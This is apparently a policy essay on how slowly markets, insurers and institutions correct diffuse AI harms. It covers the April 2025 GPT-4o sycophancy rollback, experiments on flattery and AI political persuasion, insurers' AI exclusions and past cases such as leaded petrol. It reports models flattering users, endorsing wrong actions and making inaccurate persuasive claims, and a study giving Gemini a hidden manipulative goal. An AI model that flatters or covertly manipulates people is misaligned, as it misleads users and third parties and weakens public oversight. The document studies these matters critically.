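Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of safety helping a company succeed is the self-driving car industry, where Waymo outlasted two less cautious companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. In October 2023 a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

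Customers played a small part in this, since the victims were pedestrians rather than passengers who could have switched to Waymo. A state regulator stopped Cruise's cars in California, and investors decided the business was no longer worth funding. Three companies are too few to show that safety made the difference, since Waymo also had the advantage of a rich parent company.

The example shows that companies can pay heavily for a harm that is easy to see and trace, but it involved a product that was developed slowly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can send an update to every user within two days.

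### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI did this in April 2025, with an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and the 29 April entry comes from a Sam Altman post that appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

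| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions late at night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says that all free users have the old version back and paying users will follow |
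| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

The model had praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked harmless on its own. During training, a model learns to produce replies that score well on a mixture of reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

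OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy for a similar reason. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it. The automated results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

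The repair was fast because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to persuade each owner to visit a garage, while OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had harmed one user in 1,000 per year, the rate used in the earlier exposure model, it would have harmed about 6,800 people in five days and 500,000 in a full year.

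The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot restore an older version on copies already in use. Restoring an older model also does not help someone who has already acted on the new one's advice.

Users noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy unusually quickly. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI rolled back the change after widespread reports of excessive flattery and support for delusions. Users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, which they could not have done if it had changed gradually.

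The rollback also left the earlier flattery in place, since the puzzling emails to Altman had begun in March. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users like the model. The second promise matters more, because it commits staff to overruling evidence of user approval, which a company competing for users would normally follow.

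### Experiments on what users prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people dislike being harmed by flattery. They first put 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Someone who leaves one assistant because it flatters may well find that the next one does too.

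Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot over eight rounds of messages. All participants then rated their own behaviour and the advice on seven-point scales. The table compares the flattered group's average ratings with the other group's.

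| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Part of the harm therefore falls on someone who never used the chatbot and cannot respond by cancelling a subscription.

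The flattered participants nevertheless rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the researchers give percentages, they also trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so they had not noticed the flattery. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. This is discouraging for state laws that require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI.

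Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require companies to audit a model's behaviour before releasing it. Their evidence is limited because participants had one conversation and reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do after months of use. Each participant also used only one kind of chatbot, and the unflattering kind always disapproved, so a model that disagreed tactfully might be almost as popular as one that flatters. But the flattering model also did better in OpenAI's tests on its own users, and Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of real conversations with Claude.

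Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, randomly assigned 224 people to chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted their opinions to the user's or kept them consistent. Adapting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbots and raised it in the neutral ones. Users apparently recognize flattery when a chatbot both praises and agrees with them, but not when it only agrees. Competition could then push companies to remove the compliments and keep the agreement, which would make the harm harder to notice.

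Steve Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. An overconfident user is less likely to look for a more critical assistant.

It is less clear whether people would still prefer flattery if they knew how it harmed them. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered for May 2026, is designed to test this. In it, American adults answer multiple-choice questions, then see an AI's response and rate it. Some learn the correct answers before they rate the AI, and others only afterwards. If people who know the correct answers give lower ratings to an AI that agrees with their mistakes, better information would help the market correct such errors. For personal advice, however, people seldom have correct answers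 to check against.

Competition probably works better when the buyer is not the person being flattered. A hospital that buys an assistant for its doctors wants it to point out their mistakes, and can test several products before choosing one.

### How insurers can correct a harm

Insurers have a financial reason to examine a product more closely than most customers would. Suppose a recruitment company uses AI to screen applicants and has a one in 100 chance each year of facing a $5 million discrimination claim. The expected loss is $50,000, and an insurer that adds 30 per cent for its costs and profit would charge $65,000. If regular testing for bias cut the chance to one in 500, the premium could fall to $13,000. The company would gain if the testing cost less than $52,000 a year, even if the rejected applicants knew nothing about the testing.

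According to Trout, insurers can also charge clients a deductible, monitor their conduct, refuse cover unless they follow certain practices, or fund safety research. American car insurers funded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, which gave buyers information they could not have collected themselves. A warranty or certificate from an insurer could do the same for AI, because the insurer loses money if its assessment is wrong.

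Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that will not have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Insurers reduce harm only if their efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, cites cases in which insurers failed to reduce harm, for example by underpricing risks to win customers.

For diffuse harms, a bigger problem is that liability insurers base their premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which can total much less than the harm. In the earlier example of the flattering assistant, an insurer would expect to pay $2.5 million a year and might charge $3.25 million. That is far less than the $10 million cost of the fix, so the developer would buy the insurance and leave the assistant unchanged.

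Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to catastrophes that hurt people other than the customers, and less to small harms from products, because market forces already discourage those. The sycophancy experiments are a reason to doubt that market forces discourage small harms from chatbots.

Insurers can still help with some diffuse harms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how insurers treat AI, found that those covering employment disputes now demand documented controls against bias. Since 2018 the insurer Munich Re has backed performance guarantees for AI systems, including against drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes. Drift is easy to miss, but a guarantee with a fixed standard gives the insurer and the client a reason to keep measuring the model's performance.

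### Why AI is hard to insure

An insurer needs to estimate how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. It also needs clients' losses to be largely independent, so that only a few clients have a bad year at once. Leung and colleagues add that losses must have an upper limit, the premium must be affordable, and the loss must not be deliberate.

AI strains insurers' requirement that claims be independent, because many companies rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a one per cent chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten a year. More than 20 would occur less than once in 500 years, so it can safely keep $20 million in reserve. If all the clients use one model and a single fault would hit them all, there is a 99 per cent chance of no claims and a one per cent chance of 1,000. The average is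 still ten, but the insurer now needs $1 billion. Diffuse harms from a shared model can be correlated in this way, because the same fault reaches every user.

Insurers also lack reliable data on AI incidents, and old data may be a poor guide because the technology changes quickly, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, identifies very large possible losses and the gap between what clients and insurers know as two of the main obstacles to insuring AI risks.

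The existing data cover what people sue over. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23 per cent of the cases. Insurers will therefore learn to price copyright infringement much sooner than a gradual loss of skill.

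### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers may have covered losses from it without charging for them. Insurers have begun to end this "silent AI", as the industry calls it, some by explicitly selling cover for AI losses and others by refusing to pay for them. Most of the dates below are from Leung and colleagues.

| Date | Insurer or organisation | Change |
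|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Armilla, with insurers at Lloyd's of London | Starts selling AI liability cover |
| Late 2025 | W. R. Berkley | Files an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and fiduciaries |
| 2025–26 | AIG, Great American and others | File exclusions of their own |
| January 2026 | Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording | Offers insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI |
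| January 2026 | Specialist insurers of architects and engineers | Start excluding AI-generated designs |
| March 2026 | HSB, part of Munich Re | Starts selling AI liability cover to small businesses |

Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Berkley's wording rules out claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Verisk's broadest form removes generative AI from general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers businesses for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains the worry with an AI camera that checks goods on a production line. If the camera is badly adjusted, it can pass a whole faulty batch, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

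Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use Verisk's forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt them quickly. But she said some may prefer to charge extra for AI, because a policy that excludes something every business uses is hard to sell. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

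Leung and colleagues point out that some insurers cover AI risks that others exclude, so one insurer's exclusion does not prove that nobody can insure the risk. They identified 461 public positions on particular AI risks, of which 243 offered cover, 91 excluded it and 127 were unclear. They relied partly on marketing material, so the actual policies probably cover less.

The exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A company that has to pay its own claims has more reason to be careful, if it can pay them. A small business often cannot, and it also loses an insurer that might have inspected its AI system. The largest developers have a similar difficulty. EconoFact reports that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for its lawsuits, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. The exclusions matter less for mild harms, because general liability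 policies seldom covered bad decisions or lost skills anyway.

Insurers had a similar problem with computer attacks, which their older policies also covered by accident. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reports that new wording took several years to spread, and that separate cyber insurance now brings in more than $15 billion a year in premiums. But a cyberattack is a specific event, while an AI system's output becomes part of a company's own conduct, such as its advice or hiring, so an insurer and a client could argue for years about whether a bad hiring decision arose out of AI.

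Better records would make AI easier to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the industry jointly collect data on incidents, and argues that cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers coordinate. One precedent it cites is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on closed malpractice claims to learn how patients were injured. Each hospital saw few such injuries, but the combined files revealed common causes. The same approach could reveal rare injuries from AI, but only those that led to a claim.

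## How AI affects the institutions meant to correct it

Most examples so far have assumed that the time institutions take to correct a harm doesn't depend on the harm itself. But the voters, officials, jurors and reporters who have to correct it increasingly get information and advice from AI. If AI makes them a little less likely to notice the harm or to want action, the harm itself makes correction take longer.

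Suppose institutions have a 25 per cent chance each year of correcting a harm. They will take four years on average and almost certainly succeed eventually. If AI weakens them so that this annual chance falls by a fifth every year, the chance that the harm remains uncorrected after five years rises from 24 to 39 per cent. There is also about a 26 per cent chance that it is never corrected. If AI instead strengthens them so that the annual chance rises by a fifth every year, the chance that the harm remains uncorrected after five years falls to 9 per cent.

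### How far a conversation moves opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with the model for about nine minutes. The researchers told each model which side to argue and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

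The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the change.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a persuader does not need much personal data. It does not need a very large model either, since extra training raised the effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So safeguards at the largest companies would not stop a determined campaign from building its own persuader.

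Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. About 19 per cent of all the claims were inaccurate, but in the most persuasive setups the share was nearly 30 per cent. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Users could not easily have noticed either change. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims.

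*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments with real elections that Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature*. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. American voters probably had firmer opinions because they already knew both candidates well.

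*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained after a month. Science in Poland reports that the chatbots in the Polish experiment lost 78 per cent of their effect when the researchers stopped them from citing facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. The philosopher Adina Roskies said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that it was encouraging to see evidence persuade people, but that apparent facts swayed them whether or not those facts were accurate.

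### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI with that of elite debaters and experienced canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a non-political chat.

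| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

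The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So most of the change from one conversation would disappear long before a legislature passed a law. An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote, and people who consult an AI assistant every day may have many such conversations.

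### What paid participants leave uncertain

All these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the app or talk to someone who disagrees. Participants in the 2026 debating experiments typically spent 14 minutes on a single conversation, and few people would give a political campaign that much time unpaid.

If a campaign got one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, and the results held outside the laboratory, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.65 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that would remain several months later. Reaching people is harder than persuading them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional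 campaigning. A campaign with $10 million would therefore persuade between 135,000 and 208,000 voters with chatbots and 100,000 without them. But they add that campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily.

In experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were only about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. That result may already be out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that they were more persuasive than advertisements.

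A company whose assistant people already use has little trouble reaching them. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that if both sides in a contest use the same few models, the companies that build them gain influence, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for. If an assistant consistently presented rules on AI companies as slightly less necessary than they are, that would itself be a diffuse harm, and nobody would have to pay users to listen. These experiments do not establish whether any assistant does this.

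### Persuading people against their own interests

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 results refute a broader claim that trained people can match AI at persuasion in general, but they do not settle whether this prediction is correct.

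Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to earlier tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to the last of the 2026 experiments, in which the AI persuaded participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The effect on a new donation had disappeared about four and a half months later, and giving a few pence to a children's charity does the donor little harm.

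*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour with real petitions, which required a name and email address to sign. In one of two experiments, an AI conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so experiments on opinions alone may poorly predict what people do. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

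Google DeepMind researchers came closer to testing self-interest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side. In the investment task, people who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the supplement task, the AI had no clear effect on whether people gave up money for a trial. The funds and supplements were fictitious, because deliberately harming participants would be unethical, and the study did not compare the AI with human persuaders.

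The prediction has therefore not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it properly. It may also be hard to test, since Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as limited patience. The AI's advantage over the debaters came from writing longer replies faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor might count the debaters' slower writing as a similar limitation.

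Experiments with small stakes are a reasonable guide to whether AI can change people's opinions about regulating diffuse harms, even if they reveal little about whether it could talk someone into handing over their savings. People have little at stake when they change their minds about regulation. A voter who stops caring whether legislators regulate chatbots gives up nothing that day, and may lose only a few dollars a year from the missing rule.

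### Money in politics

Campaigns already use AI to reach voters. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in that year's US midterm elections. Because the money paid for showing the advertisements, the total indicates their reach but not how many voters they persuaded. AI-generated videos are also one-way messages, and the 2025 *Science* study found that conversations with an AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

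AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections and lobbying. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. The industry is divided, though the larger sum was for the side that wants fewer state rules. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

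Diffuse harms give companies an advantage in this kind of contest. In the earlier example of the flattering assistant, the developer would save $10 million a year by avoiding a rule, so it could profitably spend millions on opposing one. If a million users shared the $50 million loss, each would lose $50, and few people would organise a campaign over that amount. Mancur Olson explained this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Like other companies, an AI company can spend money on lobbying representatives, but it can also use its product to talk to voters.

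### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because laws and elections require it, and partly because they cannot function without people. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who needs soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to obey.

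If AI takes over most of this work, that second reason weakens. Companies and governments could then drift away from what people want without any AI system rebelling, because replacing people with cheaper and better AI is a sensible choice for each organisation. Drift in one area makes drift in another harder to stop. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence legislation, and the legislation could make it easier to do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people might eventually lose their influence permanently.

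The argument applies to diffuse harms well before that point, because workers help correct them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees also tell reporters what a company knew, as dozens of current and former OpenAI staff did for the *New York Times*. A company with a tenth as many employees would have fewer people who could protest or talk to reporters.

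Some people keep political influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are reluctant to cut their benefits because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners also have property, legal rights and relatives in work, and human officials count their votes and pay their pensions. It is unclear how much influence people without jobs would keep if AI did most of the officials' work.

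Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that people will have little to do. In the Knight essay, they argue that as companies automate some tasks, people move to others, and that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Institutions would then still need people, who would keep much of their bargaining power if millions of them did the supervising, but much less if a few thousand specialists could supervise systems that had replaced millions.

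Others expect AI to protect people's influence. If everyone had a loyal assistant that read the small print and explained which policies would hurt them, people might defend their interests better. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its user is not enough, because competition between companies and countries can still push society in a direction that few people want. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how much institutions' good behaviour depends on their needing people, so it is better evidence that this outcome is possible than that it is likely.

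### AI as a help to correction

AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a study of more than 2,000 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a version of GPT-4 answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

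That effect lasted longer than the political effects in the later experiments, perhaps because a conspiracy theory rests on particular claims that facts can rebut. According to Waldron, the arguments also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the improvement did not depend on trust in AI. A similar conversation could help someone who believes that a harmful product is safe. Someone could also use the same method to spread false beliefs, and Hackenburg and Wagner's team note that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

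Disclosure can reduce unwanted persuasion if it is specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 60 British policy issues where an earlier experiment had found people's views easy to influence. A simple label had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them and showing them its instructions made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which reports two studies with 3,208 participants, found that a short warning also helped. These findings suggest that a state law requiring chatbots to reveal what their operators have told them to argue would protect voters more than one requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. A campaign using its own model might ignore either law.

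AI persuasion could also help victims organise. Many people would probably support action against a small harm but never get round to demanding it, and AI moved such people most in the petition experiments. A consumer group with little money could use a chatbot to turn passive agreement into signatures or complaints. Like campaigns, it would first have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

Researchers and officials can use AI to get through more material, as Rowe and colleagues did with Reddit posts. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI tool called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and help choose which sites to inspect. A month later, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. A tool like this saves time only if checking its answers takes less time than doing the work without it.

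The people a regulator oversees can use AI too. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal US rules on internet providers were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them. The fakes were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text. A language model could word each fake comment differently, and officials would then need AI to find the real complaints.

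### Which steps AI can shorten

AI helps most with noticing a harm, because that mostly means searching complaints, conversations and records. It can also speed up software repairs. The time needed to trace a cause depends on the harm, because AI can design a study and analyse the results in days, but it cannot make a slow illness appear sooner or supply a control group.

Decisions are harder to speed up because much of the time they take goes to giving people a chance to object. In a trial, both sides need time to examine the evidence, question witnesses and appeal. AI can help lawyers read documents faster, but it can also help them file more. Legislators can draft a bill with AI in an afternoon and then spend two years negotiating it. A judge or a legislature could in principle delegate the decision itself to AI, which would save time but give up the public control that Kulveit and colleagues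 fear losing.

Suppose a harm would take six and a half years to correct without AI. The following figures are invented to show how much the correction time depends on the slowest steps.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 18 | 3 | Someone has to look for the harm |
| Tracing the cause | 24 | 18 | Effects take time to appear |
| Deciding | 30 | 27 | Hearings, negotiation and appeals |
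| Repairing | 6 | 3 | People and organisations have to change their habits |
| Total | 78 | 51 | |

AI cuts the time spent noticing the harm by five sixths, but the total lag by only about a third. If the harm affected 800,000 people a year, as in the earlier exposure model, the 27 months saved would spare 1.8 million people. Even if noticing and repairing took no time, the lag would still be 45 months.

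The saving also assumes that AI does not slow the decision. If lobbying or a gradual change in voters' beliefs added 27 months to the 27 in the table, the correction would take as long as it did without AI. Institutions can prevent some of this delay by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action, because an existing rule does not need a new majority each time a harm appears.

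## How long past diffuse harms took to correct

The invented harm in the last table took six and a half years to correct without AI, but the best-known real cases took decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of hazards that governments left uncontrolled long after the first warnings. The dates below for asbestos and leaded petrol come mostly from those volumes.

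In the table, a warning counts if it came from someone with relevant expertise. An action is decisive if it did much to reduce use of the product, and the reduction is substantial once use has fallen to half its peak or less.

| Harm | First credible warning | Strong evidence | First decisive action | Substantial reduction | Years from warning to action | Years from warning to reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
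| Asbestos (UK) | 1898 | 1930 | 1984 | By 1993 | 86 | Up to 95 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1979 | 1973 | 1980 | 51 | 58 |
| Tobacco (US) | 1939 | 1950 | 1970 | 2009 | 31 | 70 |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | By 1995 | 13 | Up to 21 |
| Social media and teenagers (US) | 2011 | Disputed | 2026 | Not yet | 15 | Unknown |

Some of these dates are debatable. Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions before 1969, so the table uses the stricter rules of 1984. The asbestos reduction is for imports into the European Union. For social media, the table starts in 2011, when the American Academy of Pediatrics warned about "Facebook depression". If that warning was premature, the count could start in 2021, when newspapers reported on Meta's internal research, and the time to action would shrink to five years.

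The table also makes correction look faster than it was, in two ways. It counts from the warning, but the correction lag begins with the harm, and companies had sold CFCs for more than 40 years by the time of the 1974 warning. And it measures use, but people keep falling ill after use declines. US cigarette sales peaked in 1981, more than 30 years after two large studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the lung cancer death rate among American men peaked about a decade later. Britain banned asbestos in 1999 but still recorded more than 2,000 deaths a year in the early 2020s from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

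Asbestos harms took longest to correct, partly because the diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe a "latency lacuna". By the time researchers could show what a given level of dust had done to workers, factories had become less dusty, and companies could say that the findings applied only to earlier conditions. Nobody could disprove this for another 20 years or more. AI companies can argue within months that findings apply only to earlier systems.

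By 1965 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of the expected 52,600 victims.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop engine "knock", in which petrol ignites too early, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead would do this. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

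A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust from leaded gasoline would probably hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the additive on animals, on condition that Ethyl, the company that sold it, could approve drafts of the findings.

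In 1924 about a dozen workers who made the lead additive for petrol died, and others became mentally ill. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference that lasted less than seven hours. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, answered that 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings, but had not.

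Twenty-seven months was too short for mild poisoning to show, and nobody was looking for it, though Hayhurst's argument would be reasonable for a product that kills people quickly. A government committee then examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, over seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and urged long-term research. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive.

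Most of those studies came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the industry had founded. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. This seemed to confirm his conclusion, but the farmers had also absorbed lead from human activities. Researchers who study AI assistants face a similar shortage of unexposed people to compare with users.

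The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth. He kept finding lead contamination in laboratory samples and decided to trace it. In a 1965 paper, he concluded that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than those of their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. The Public Health Service did not renew its long-standing contract with Patterson, and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled its own.

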